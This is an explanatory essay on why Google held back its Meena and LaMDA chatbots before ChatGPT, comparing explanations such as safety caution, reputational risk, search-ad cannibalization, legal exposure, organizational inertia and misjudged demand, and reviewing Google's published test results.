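# Why Google held back its chatbots before ChatGPT: safety caution or organizational inertia

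## What Google built and what it kept from the public, 2018 to 2022

By January 2020, Google had a chatbot that could hold an open-ended written conversation, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's researchers called it Meena and later developed it into LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Thousands of Google employees used LaMDA, but the only members of the public with access were a few invited testers and the users of a narrow test app that opened three months before ChatGPT. In February 2023, Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, built partly on the LaMDA work.

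Insiders and outside observers disagree about why Google waited. Some credit its rules on responsible AI. Others point to fear of embarrassment, the search-advertising business, legal risk, slow internal approvals, or a failure to see what chatbots were good for. The answer also depends heavily on what exactly Google withheld and whether anyone decided to withhold it.

### Language models, hallucination and RLHF

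A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. It produces sentences by adding each predicted word to the text and then predicting again. The models in this history use the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers invented and made freely available in 2017. *LaMDA*, Google's 2021 announcement of its model of the same name, explained that a Transformer takes in a sentence or paragraph, weighs how the words relate to one another, and predicts what comes next.

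That procedure does not check whether the words are true. When a model lacks the information for a reply, it tends to produce something plausible but false, which researchers call a hallucination. Some tools built on LaMDA recommended restaurants that did not exist, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation.

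Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a later stage of training that makes a text predictor behave more like an assistant. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers for ChatGPT first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality, and a second model learned from those rankings to score new answers. Over several rounds, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot toward answers that scored well. The method reduced harmful and false replies but did not end them. OpenAI admitted at the launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing nonsense, partly because this stage of training has no source of truth.

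### The AI Principles and Meena, 2018 to 2020

On 7 June 2018 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published seven AI Principles in a document that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. More than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. The clauses that were later relevant to chatbots were more general. Google promised to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly those related to characteristics such as race, gender and religious belief, under the heading "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". It also promised, under "Be built and tested for safety", to use practices "to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm" and, in appropriate cases, to test in "constrained environments".

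Google called its AI Principles concrete standards that would govern its research and products, but they did not specify what error rate or level of bias was acceptable for release. Where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which it had to judge product by product.

Around the same time, Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started a chatbot as a side project. Google had worked on chatbots before. Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist the company hired in 2013, built several, including one based on a novel he was writing. De Freitas wanted a program that could imitate human conversation more closely than any earlier attempt. The project stayed secret while he and others refined the chatbot's replies.

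The public first heard of Meena on 28 January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described a network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, trained on 40 billion words from public social-media conversations. (De Freitas signed the paper as Daniel Adiwardana.) Many earlier chatbots relied on hand-written rules or stored replies, but Meena was a single network that took in up to seven turns of a conversation and generated the next. In the researchers' tests, its replies came closer to the human standard than those of its rivals. It had no set task or subject, and the crowd workers who evaluated it could chat about anything.

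The team published sample conversations with the paper, after a separate classifier had removed replies that might be sensitive or toxic. In the accompanying blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of the difficulty of safety and bias. They added that the company was considering releasing the model checkpoint, the file of trained parameters that would let other researchers run Meena themselves, and might do so in the coming months, but Google never released it.

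In addition to a paper, Meena's developers proposed a limited release like that of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI had recently shared with researchers but at first withheld from the public for fear of abuse. Google's leadership rejected the proposal, saying Meena did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager for the chatbot, quoted by Fox Business.

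### LaMDA inside the company, 2020 to 2022

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, joined the project, and the team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer looked for a way to put it into Google Assistant, the helper on phones and home speakers that more than 500 million people a month used for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team began experiments in which LaMDA answered user questions. Executives did not release a public demo, people familiar with the work told the Journal.

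Language models had by then become a contentious subject at Google. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google criticized the research and denied that it had fired her. In May 2021 it promised to double its AI ethics group.

A week after that promise, on 18 May, Pichai presented LaMDA at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021) recounted two conversations, one with the model posing as a paper airplane and the other as the dwarf planet Pluto. Both were recordings that researchers had prepared only days before, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. 9to5Google noted at the time that LaMDA was not live in any product. In the published version of the speech, Google (2021) looked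 forward to conversation features in Assistant, Search and Workspace (its office software) and spoke of exploring access for developers and business customers, but gave no dates.

De Freitas and Shazeer were already frustrated and took steps toward starting their own company. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. The company released its role-playing chatbots to the public the following year. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the start-up's team, and Shazeer left again in June 2026 to join OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

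Access widened slowly during 2022. At that May's conference, Pichai (2022) said that Google had opened LaMDA to thousands of employees and that their testing had reduced inaccurate and offensive replies. He also announced LaMDA 2, an improved version, and AI Test Kitchen, an app through which outsiders could try it. Google may have had a larger release in mind. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, said that the company considered releasing a version of the model at the conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside Google. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reported that Google placed him on leave in early June for breaching confidentiality. The company later fired him and has said that his concerns lacked merit.

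AI Test Kitchen opened on 25 August 2022 to small groups of users in the United States who had requested access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Registration in Australia followed on 20 October. The app offered three exercises:

- In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to explore it in the imagination.
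- In "List It", the user gave a goal or topic and LaMDA broke it down into subtasks.
- In "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)", the user could converse freely, but only about dogs. When Pichai described the demo in May, his example was a user who asks about cricket and finds the model steering back to dogs.

9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* described the demo for chatting about dogs as the one most like other companies' chatbots. Filters blocked sexual, hateful, violent and otherwise prohibited text, and users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Chung (2022), in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*, wrote that these protections had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Google's adversarial testers had still got LaMDA to produce replies that stereotyped people by gender or cultural background. In a 2026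 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Pichai said the app was tightly limited because Google lacked a complete RLHF version of LaMDA.

Google invited the novelist Robin Sloan and several other authors to test Wordcraft, an experimental writing assistant derived from LaMDA, according to *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023). The article also includes an early November 2022 interview in which Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, ruled out uncontrolled public access to such tools "at this stage".

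Four weeks after that interview, OpenAI released ChatGPT online for free as a "research preview". Anyone could open an account and raise almost any subject. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a million people had signed up within five days. DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google had bought, had also decided against releasing a chatbot, Sparrow, which it had trained with human feedback, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

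### What the public got instead

Before ChatGPT, Google withheld open-ended conversation with a general chatbot from the public but published much of the research behind it, including the Transformer, a detailed description of Meena's design, and LaMDA's methods. Google Research's *LaMDA* describes how the team trained the model to consult an outside information-retrieval system so that its statements had better support, and includes a sample chat in which LaMDA played Mount Everest.

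Google also used Transformer models in its products. BERT, which Google released to researchers in 2018, interprets text but does not converse. It reads each word in relation to all the others in a sentence, so it can take small words into account. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gave the example of a query about a Brazilian traveller who needs a visa for the United States. The older system missed the meaning of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Google announced BERT's arrival in Search on 25 October 2019 (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). At first BERT helped with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. By February 2022 it was used in almost every English query, according to Google's *How AI powers great search results*.

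MUM, the Multitask Unified Model that Google introduced in May 2021, had a smaller role in Search than BERT. It could generate language as well as interpret it, but in early 2022 it only helped to recognize the names of Covid vaccines and suggest related topics in video results, and it had no role in ranking pages, according to Search Engine Land, which spoke to Google's search liaison. Pichai has cited both models as proof that Google put Transformers to use in Search immediately. That is roughly right for BERT, though it reached Search a year after its release.

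Google did ship some machine-written text. At the May 2022 conference, Pichai announced automatic summaries for Google Docs, which a language model writes from the user's own document. Unlike a chatbot that talks about anything, a summary has a natural end and a source the reader can check. No Google product offered the general public such a chatbot before December 2022.

### Refusals, and launches that never came

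In some cases, someone proposed giving people access to the chatbot and someone with authority declined. The decision against a Meena demo in January 2020 has the strongest evidence, because Google announced it. Nemade, a named participant, is the source for the rejection of a limited release. A Google spokesman has confirmed in general terms that the chatbot went through many reviews and that the company barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. Unnamed sources reported the refusal of a public LaMDA demo. Only Lemoine says that Google abandoned a release in May 2022, and he attributes that decision to his own claims.

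In other cases the record shows only that Google released nothing. Google said in 2020 that it might share the Meena checkpoint, and it did not later announce a decision against doing so. In 2021 it said it looked forward to conversation features in Assistant, Search and Workspace, but eighteen months later the public still could not converse with LaMDA in any of them. Elizabeth Reid, the vice president of search, told the Journal that from early 2022 Google had internal demonstrations of search products with answers from tools like LaMDA. She did not describe any proposal to launch them at that time, or any refusal to do so.

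The claim that Google acted on principle, or to protect its reputation or advertising, requires evidence that people considered a release and decided against it. Projects that never reached such a decision can support the view that routine and divided authority were to blame, but that view must also account for the refusals that did take place.

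## The competing explanations and what each one predicts

Six explanations could account for Google's restraint: principled caution (protecting users and society), reputational caution (protecting its name), cannibalization (losing search-advertising revenue), legal exposure, organizational inertia (routines that keep a company from acting) and misjudged demand (failing to see how many people would want a chatbot).

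Several of these explanations can be true at once, and nearly all of them fit the fact that Google waited to release a chatbot and then hurried once ChatGPT came out. They differ in what else they predict Google would have done.

### The two motives behind "safety"

Principled caution means holding a product back to prevent harm to users or society, even if the delay hurts the company, while reputational caution means holding it back to protect the company from embarrassment or a loss of trust. The word "safety" covers both, and the same risk often raises both concerns. If a chatbot invents a drug dose, a user who follows the advice may fall ill, and the company gets the blame.

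Sometimes only one motive applies. A chatbot that gets a well-known fact wrong in a public demonstration makes its owner look incompetent, though nobody is worse off. Hundreds of fake product reviews written with a chatbot deceive their readers, but those readers cannot tell whose model produced the text. A company worried only about its reputation would fear the botched demonstration but could ignore the reviews.

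Google's executives mixed the motives of protecting users and protecting the company at a staff meeting in December 2022, when an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said it had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. Executives also contrasted Google with start-ups that had little to lose, Gizmodo reported. Those remarks concern the company's reputation. But Pichai and Dean added that a mistake would be more serious at Google because people have to trust the answers they get there, according to Newsio (2022). That reason fits both motives, because a false answer from a trusted source misleads users and erodes the trust that brings them back. All three outlets relied on one CNBC report, so they count as a single account.

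*Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, spoke the same month of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". His remark is also consistent with either motive.

Google's greater caution than start-ups is weak evidence that it was protecting its reputation rather than its users. Billions of people used its search engine, far more than had tried ChatGPT. At the same error rate, a chatbot offered to all of them would mislead far more people, so a company that cared only about users would also have to be more careful than a start-up. But a trial with a few thousand volunteers exposes the same number of people whoever runs it, so concern for users gives Google no more reason to avoid one than a start-up has. A company worried about its reputation has reason to fear even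 a small trial, because one screenshot of an offensive reply can spread worldwide. Principled caution therefore allows small, supervised releases that reputational caution might rule out.

The best evidence that Google acted on principle would be a decision to hold back a chatbot that executives expected to be profitable. If they expected it to earn little, holding it back was not much of a sacrifice, whatever reason they gave.

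### Cannibalization and the replacement effect

Cannibalization happens when a company's new product takes revenue from its existing one. Google sells ads beside its search results, so it could lose a chance to show them each time a chatbot answered a question directly.

The economist Kenneth Arrow worked out the underlying logic in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared what a cost-cutting invention is worth to a monopolist and to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the monopolist earns a profit of P before the invention and P′ after it, it gains only P′ − P from inventing, because the new profit replaces the old one. The outsider has no old profit to lose and can earn up to P′. Economists later named this the replacement effect.

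In an invented example, a product costs 10 to make, and buyers want 16 − p units at a price of p.

- **Before the invention.** A monopolist does best by selling 3 units at 13, for a profit of 9. In a competitive industry the price is 10 and buyers take 6 units.
- **A small invention cuts the cost to 8.** The monopolist now sells 4 units at 12 and earns 16, a gain of 7. An outside inventor can charge competitive firms the whole saving of 2 on each of their 6 units, and earns 12.
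- **A large invention cuts the cost to 2.** The monopolist sells 7 units at 9 and earns 49, a gain of 40. The outsider can set a royalty that leads to the same price and output, and earns the full 49.

Arrow proved that the gap between the two rewards widens as inventions get larger, up to the size of the monopolist's old profit. Here the gap grows from 5 to 9, but the ratio of the rewards falls from about 1.7 to 1.2. An existing profit therefore reduces the incentive to innovate proportionally more when the improvement is modest. An executive who saw chatbots as a small improvement on search had more reason to protect search than one who expected an enormous new business.

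Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. If newcomers could enter with their own innovations, he considered the market closer to competition than to monopoly. Google was in such a market because it had published the Transformer and its engineers could leave, which Arrow listed as one way knowledge spreads between firms. Once a rival can launch a similar product, the incumbent may lose its old profit whatever it does, so it has a reason to move first. Economists call this preemption.

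Arrow's example was also a cheaper way to make an existing product, whereas a chatbot is a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive than a newcomer to introduce a new product, because it can set the prices of the old and new products together, while the newcomer has to compete with the old product's seller. In the paper's model, the monopolist's incentive is stronger exactly when the new product is higher quality than the old one. Before ChatGPT, a chatbot was better than a search engine at drafting a letter but worse at getting facts right, so the model doesn't clearly predict whether Google or a newcomer had the stronger incentive.

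In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) modelled the choices of competing hard-disk manufacturers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to innovate before their rivals did, and a substantial cost advantage over newcomers, yet they innovated less. Cannibalization, the loss of existing sales to a firm's own new product, explained at least 57 percent of the difference. Concern for an existing product can therefore hold a company back even when rivals are close. Igami could measure this effect because many firms faced similar choices over many years. Google is a single company that made a handful of decisions, so the evidence has to come from documents and from differences in how it treated its products.

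Google's spending on Meena and LaMDA is consistent with the cannibalization explanation. A company that feared for its search revenue could still pay for a chatbot to have one ready, while preferring that no company, itself included, be the first to launch one.

### Christensen's account of incumbents

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen offered a broader theory of why leading companies lose to newcomers. He distinguished sustaining technologies, which improve established products in ways that mainstream customers already value, from disruptive technologies, which at first perform worse by those standards. A few customers at the edge of the market like disruptive technologies for other reasons, and these technologies improve until they can compete for mainstream customers too.

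BERT was a sustaining technology for Google because it made search results more relevant. A chatbot looks more disruptive, since it was less reliable than Search but could do things Search could not. It fits Christensen's theory imperfectly, though, because disruptive products are typically simpler and cheaper than the ones they displace, and a large language model is hardly either.

In the disk-drive industry, the dominant firm kept its lead through only two of six changes in product architecture. Christensen blamed good management. Well-run companies listen to their most profitable customers and efficiently kill ideas those customers don't want. They also need big markets. To grow by 20 percent, a company with $40 million in revenue needs $8 million in new sales, but one with $4 billion needs $800 million, and no new market is that large. The larger company's employees follow processes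 and priorities that suit the existing business, and its planners ask for data about markets that don't yet exist.

The innovator's dilemma covers several mechanisms, which support different explanations of Google's delay. Reluctance to trade a high-margin product for a low-margin one is close to the cannibalization explanation. Fixed processes are a form of inertia, and planners without data will misjudge demand. Saying that Google faced an innovator's dilemma therefore doesn't explain why it waited. The theory is also widely admired but little tested. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites commentators who observed that people rarely question its predictive power.

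### Organizational inertia

Organizational inertia is a failure to act that comes from a company's routines, approval layers and division of authority, rather than from a decision that acting would be wrong. It need not be a sign of incompetence. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman traced it to the public's preference for organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do both, an organization has to repeat its procedures faithfully every day, which makes them hard to change. Unreliable organizations tend to fail, so the survivors tend to be inert. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to increase with age and size, and they defined an organization as inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change.

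*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) later turned the argument into formal theorems. In a closed population of organizations, the median level of inertia rises over time. Selection favors inertia more strongly when an organization's design is intricate and its structure is opaque, so that people cannot easily foresee how a change in one unit will affect the others.

A launch review, the set of internal approvals that a Google product needs before release, is a routine of this kind. It makes releases more consistent and records who approved them, but it also adds people who can delay them. Hannan and Freeman expected an organization's core features, such as its mission and main technology, to resist change more than its peripheral ones. Their theory would therefore better explain slowness in rebuilding Search around generated answers than the absence of a small, separate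 chatbot. It also describes which organizations survive in large populations, so it cannot show that inertia caused any particular delay at Google.

Clark Gilbert's work on newspapers facing the internet comes closer to a single company's choices. In 2005 Gilbert separated two forms of inertia:

- **Resource rigidity** is a failure to change what a company invests in.
- **Routine rigidity** is a failure to change the processes that use those investments.

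According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, from the business school ESCP, Gilbert argued that managers overcome resource rigidity if and only if they see a change as a threat. But the same sense of threat makes their routines more rigid. A newspaper whose managers feel threatened might spend heavily on a website and then run it like the printed paper. ESCP was summarizing a later study that repeated Gilbert's work and extended it to other settings because the original had limitations. *Change in the presence of residual fit* (Gilbert, 2006) followed one newspaper organization's move into digital publishing and found a similar pattern, in which opportunities typically prompted no response until managers perceived a threat.

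Google was already paying for chatbot research before ChatGPT, so resource rigidity can explain at most a shortage of money and staff for turning that research into products. Routine rigidity is the more likely form of inertia. If Gilbert is right, Google should have responded to ChatGPT by moving money and people quickly while keeping its approval routines in place or making them stricter. If Google quickly loosened its reviews instead, that would count against Gilbert's theory and suggest that executives had chosen the strict reviews and could change them. However, a chief executive can also order a single exception without changing the routine.

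Inertia and cannibalization are hard to separate inside a large company. Suppose a manager whose bonus depends on search revenue takes months to answer a proposal for a chatbot. The delay looks like bureaucracy, but the manager has a financial reason for it. Kaplan and Henderson (2005), in *Inertia and incentives*, observed that economists had studied incentives in detail while organization theorists concentrated on culture, networks and ways of framing problems. One way to classify such a delay is to ask whether the manager would have answered promptly if search revenue had been safe. If so, the cause was cannibalization, and otherwise it was inertia.

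### Legal exposure and misjudged demand

Legal exposure means holding a product back for fear of damages, fines or orders from a court or regulator. Unlike reputational caution, it requires someone with a legal claim. A silly answer can embarrass Google without breaking any law, but Google can be fined for how it uses personal data even if no customer notices. Laws also differ between countries, so a company worried about them would launch first where the rules are lenient. A wealthy company has more legal reason for care than a start-up because it is a more attractive target for a lawsuit. Curry's article also raised the possibility that regulators might step in if companies deployed AI carelessly. A bad launch could then bring new rules for Google's other products as well.

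The misjudged-demand explanation is that the people who could have approved a chatbot did not see how useful or popular it would be. It has to be about those people, since De Freitas and Shazeer believed in the product strongly enough to leave and build their own. Christensen argued that able managers make this mistake because forecasts for markets that do not yet exist are consistently poor, and companies that insist on such forecasts either fail to act or choose badly. Christensen and Bower found that companies direct money and enthusiasm to projects for powerful customers, while projects without customers languish without anyone needing to veto them.

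Dean told the December 2022 meeting that chat "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022), which relayed CNBC's report. The remark may show that he learned something from ChatGPT's popularity, but it is weak evidence of what he had expected before. He then went straight on to the models' problems.

Low expectations also strengthen every other objection. If executives think a product will earn almost nothing, a small legal or reputational risk is enough to stop it. They may then sincerely record safety as the reason, even though they would have released the product had they foreseen the demand.

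### Why a change of course fits almost every motive

Google sped up its chatbot work after ChatGPT appeared, but it is hard to infer its earlier motives from that change. A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers and arbitrary units, shows why.

Suppose a company launches a chatbot first only if

N > D + R + L

where N is the chatbot's expected profit, D the search profit it would displace, R the expected reputational loss and L the expected legal loss. Let N = 2, D = 3, R = 2 and L = 0.5. The losses add up to 5.5, so the company waits.

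Then a rival launches. The company will now lose 80 percent of D whether or not it launches, so its own launch puts only the remaining 0.6 at risk. The public has seen another chatbot make mistakes and is more forgiving, so R falls to 0.8. L stays the same. The losses from launching now total 1.9, which is less than 2, so the company launches.

The same thing happens if the company has no search profit to protect, or no reputation to lose:

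| Case | Losses before the rival's launch | Decision | Losses after it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 | Wait | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.9 | Launch |
| No displaced search profit (D = 0) | 0 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Wait | 0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | Launch |
| No reputational loss (R = 0) | 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5 | Wait | 0.6 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.1 | Launch |

An observer who sees only the decisions cannot tell these companies apart, so a reversal after a rival's launch does not show whether the company had been protecting its advertising or its reputation. In the first case, either motive alone would have made the company wait, so it would be wrong to call one the real cause and the other an excuse.

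Misjudged demand also produces a reversal. If D and R are zero and executives first put N at 0.3, the legal loss of 0.5 outweighs it and they wait. When a rival's success shows them that N is really 2, they launch. Inertia does not fit the formula, because an inert company may fail to launch even when the sum favors launching. A rival can still prompt its executives to do the sum.

Legal exposure is the exception. If D and R are zero and L is 2.5, the company waits both before and after the rival's launch, because that launch does not make the company's own chatbot lawful. The company would launch only if the rival's launch changed the legal risk, for example by drawing the first lawsuits and showing how courts would rule.

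Even a company that wants to minimize public harm may release a chatbot it had held back once a rival releases one. Suppose the company will add no more than 2 units of harm, and its chatbot would cause 5 if it were the only one available. If a rival's product would cause 4 of those units anyway, the company's release adds only 1, which is within its limit. If its chatbot is safer than the rival's, releasing it may even reduce the total harm by drawing users away.

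This defense of a principled reversal assumes a fixed limit on harm, but the test in Google's AI Principles was whether benefits substantially outweighed risks. A rival's launch also reduces the benefits that a second chatbot adds, because many of the same people already have one. If benefits and harms shrink together, the balance doesn't change. A company following that rule would need another reason to reverse, such as evidence that its product was safer than the one people were already using.

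### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Which products Google released and which it held back is better evidence of its motives than the date of a single launch. A chatbot that writes bedtime stories replaces few searches but can still produce offensive text. A tool that answers shopping questions from approved sources is less likely to embarrass Google but competes directly with search advertising. If Google held back the chatbot and released the shopping tool, concern for its reputation would explain the decision better than fear of losing search revenue.

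Harmless products are the best test for inertia. If a product is unlikely to hurt anyone, embarrass the company, attract a lawsuit or replace a Google search, only inertia or a lack of interest can explain a long delay. But few products are harmless in all these ways. A chatbot that talks only about dogs can still give an embarrassing reply, though it is unlikely to injure its users.

Reasons people wrote down at the time deserve more weight than explanations they gave after ChatGPT's success, when they had a missed opportunity to excuse. But the written record is skewed, because an employee can safely write that a product is not ready for users and has good reason not to write that it would hurt search revenue. The absence of memos about lost advertising is therefore weaker evidence against the cannibalization explanation than the absence of safety tests would be against the principled caution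 explanation.

An ethics reviewer's veto is evidence of principled caution only if the reviewer could stop a product that executives wanted. If executives could overrule the reviewer whenever a launch looked profitable, the review is little evidence of what the company would have given up for safety.

| Explanation | Which products Google holds back | Reasons people record at the time | Who can say no | How fast policy changes | What happens to harmless products |
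|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principled caution | Those likely to harm users or society, even if nobody would blame Google | Specific harms, test results, conditions for release | Ethics and safety reviewers, even when a launch would pay | Slowly, as safety results improve; faster if a release would add little harm | Google releases them |
| Reputational caution | Those that could embarrass Google under its own name, including small trials | Press coverage, public trust, damage to the brand | Communications staff and senior executives | Quickly, once the public tolerates a rival's mistakes | Google releases them unless they could make it look foolish |
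| Cannibalization | Those that answer questions people would otherwise search for, especially questions that attract advertising | Forecasts of lost searches or revenue, if anyone writes them down | Search and advertising executives, and the chief executive | Quickly, once a rival threatens the same revenue | Google releases them if they do not compete with Search |
| Organizational inertia | Those with no clear owner or with many approvals to collect, whatever their risk | Few firm objections; requests for more review, unanswered proposals, missed dates | Many people can delay, and few can approve | Money and staff move quickly under threat; routines change slowly unless a top executive overrides them | They wait as well |
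| Legal exposure | Those that raise a particular legal claim, with differences between countries | Lawyers' advice about named laws or claims | Lawyers, and executives who follow their advice | Slowly, after rulings, new laws or changes to the product | Google releases them unless they raise the same legal problem |
| Misjudged demand | Those without proven users or a forecast of large sales | Low forecasts, other priorities, little discussion of a launch | Whoever assigns staff and money; nobody needs a veto | Quickly, once a rival attracts users | Google neglects them if they seem to have no market |

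## What Google's own papers show about readiness

Google's researchers published test results for Meena in January 2020 and for LaMDA in January 2022, while the company was holding both chatbots back. In these tests, Meena conversed almost as well as a person, but its developers published no measure of its safety. LaMDA was safer and more accurate than an ordinary language model but still fell well short of human performance. Whether it was ready depends on the standard used, since the models that OpenAI's customers were using in 2022 also had serious flaws.

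### Meena's near-human score

Adiwardana and colleagues devised a measure for Meena called the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit many other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer would be specific. The SSA is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

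The second question keeps dull chatbots from scoring well. The team built one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70 percent of its replies sensible but none specific, which gave it an SSA of 35 percent.

In free conversations of at least 14 turns, Meena scored 79 percent, compared with 86 percent for people talking to each other. Two established chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, each scored 56 percent. People fell short of 100 mainly because they were often vague. Of their remarks, 97 percent made sense, but only 75 percent were specific.

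A high SSA did not mean that Meena was safe or accurate. Workers were supposed to mark false replies as not sensible, but one test used 1,477 fixed conversation openings that were mostly social chat and included no factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. The team gave testers no incentive to provoke the chatbot, and it ran a filter for toxic replies during the tests without reporting how many the filter missed. In one published conversation, Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*, then said their main characters were Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck. In another, it said it lived in southern Arizona, where there was "plenty of surfing to be had".

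The paper's main text does not discuss a public demonstration. Google explained its refusal to offer one in the accompanying announcement, where it also named factual accuracy as an area for future work, according to 9to5Google (2020). MIT Technology Review thought the refusal was probably wise and recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic abuse within hours of its 2016 release on Twitter.

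The lack of a published safety score was a good reason for Google not to open Meena to everyone in January 2020. It was a weaker reason to reject the limited release that Meena's developers proposed, because that release could have helped find the model's faults.

### LaMDA's safety and accuracy

Google's 2022 paper on LaMDA included the safety tests missing from the Meena paper. The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and learned from 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages. The team measured three things:

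- Quality was the average of sensibleness, specificity and a new score for interestingness, which rewarded replies that were witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity.
- Safety was the share of replies that broke none of a list of rules, which the team based on Google's AI Principles.
- Groundedness was the share of replies with claims about the outside world that authoritative sources could support.

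To improve safety, the team had people hold 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics and some tried to provoke unsafe replies. Other workers then marked which replies broke the rules. The team used these labels to fine-tune LaMDA, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it could predict whether a reply was unsafe. In conversation, LaMDA drafted several replies, discarded those it rated as too risky and sent the best of the rest. The team also used LaMDA's ratings to pick 800,000 good replies from the original training data, and trained it to write more like them.

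To improve groundedness, workers checked LaMDA's claims with a search tool and corrected its replies, and the model learned to imitate them. For example, when a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first drafted a reply crediting her with inspiring the artist Miró, whose career was nearly over before her first solo exhibition. Its searches found no support for this, so it wrote instead that she had practiced Japanese flower arrangement, and cited a source.

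Fine-tuning improved quality, safety and groundedness in LaMDA models of every size the team tried. Without fine-tuning, larger models were hardly safer than smaller ones, because they had learned from text with both safe and unsafe examples. The fine-tuned LaMDA gave sensible replies 92.3 percent of the time and scored higher than the crowd workers on interestingness.

On safety and groundedness, however, LaMDA was "still far from the crowdworkers' performance". Known sources supported 73.2 percent of its replies that made factual claims. When LaMDA played Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, crowdworkers found 65 percent of its replies helpful, up from 18 percent without fine-tuning, but they could not trace facts in about 30 percent of the replies to a known source.

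The safety test used deliberately provocative conversations, so an ordinary user would probably have seen fewer unsafe replies than the score implied. But the researchers warned that their testers mostly found common problems and could miss rare, severe ones. They also worried about biases that no single reply would reveal, such as rarely mentioning women as chief executives. Users might mistake the chatbot for a person, and someone could use it to imitate a real person's style and spread false information. The team had written its rules for American society and tested them with American workers, although Google's products are used worldwide.

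Some of LaMDA's safety rules clearly protected users, such as the ban on instructions for violence. Others protected Google at least as much, such as the rules against shocking profanity and against anything readers could take as support for a political candidate. The team combined all the rules into one score, so LaMDA's shortfall is consistent with both principled caution and concern for Google's reputation.

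The researchers called this version a recipe for building production-ready models, "not the final version of LaMDA". They did not say what score would make it ready, and suggested that different uses might need different levels of safety and groundedness. For example, an invented fact is dangerous in medical advice but may be welcome in a bedtime story. LaMDA could therefore have been ready for some uses long before it was ready to answer questions on any subject.

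The paper's warnings also don't show who decided against a release, or why. De Freitas and Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper, had wanted Google to put LaMDA into a product. Others at Google may have thought the flaws described there ruled that out, or may have had reasons that no research paper would mention.

### OpenAI's and DeepMind's models

OpenAI's closest published counterpart to LaMDA was InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how this training made the model better at doing what users asked. One example used a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 added three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began the story.

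Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. The first stage of training, on answers written by people, produced part of the gain, and the later stages added more.

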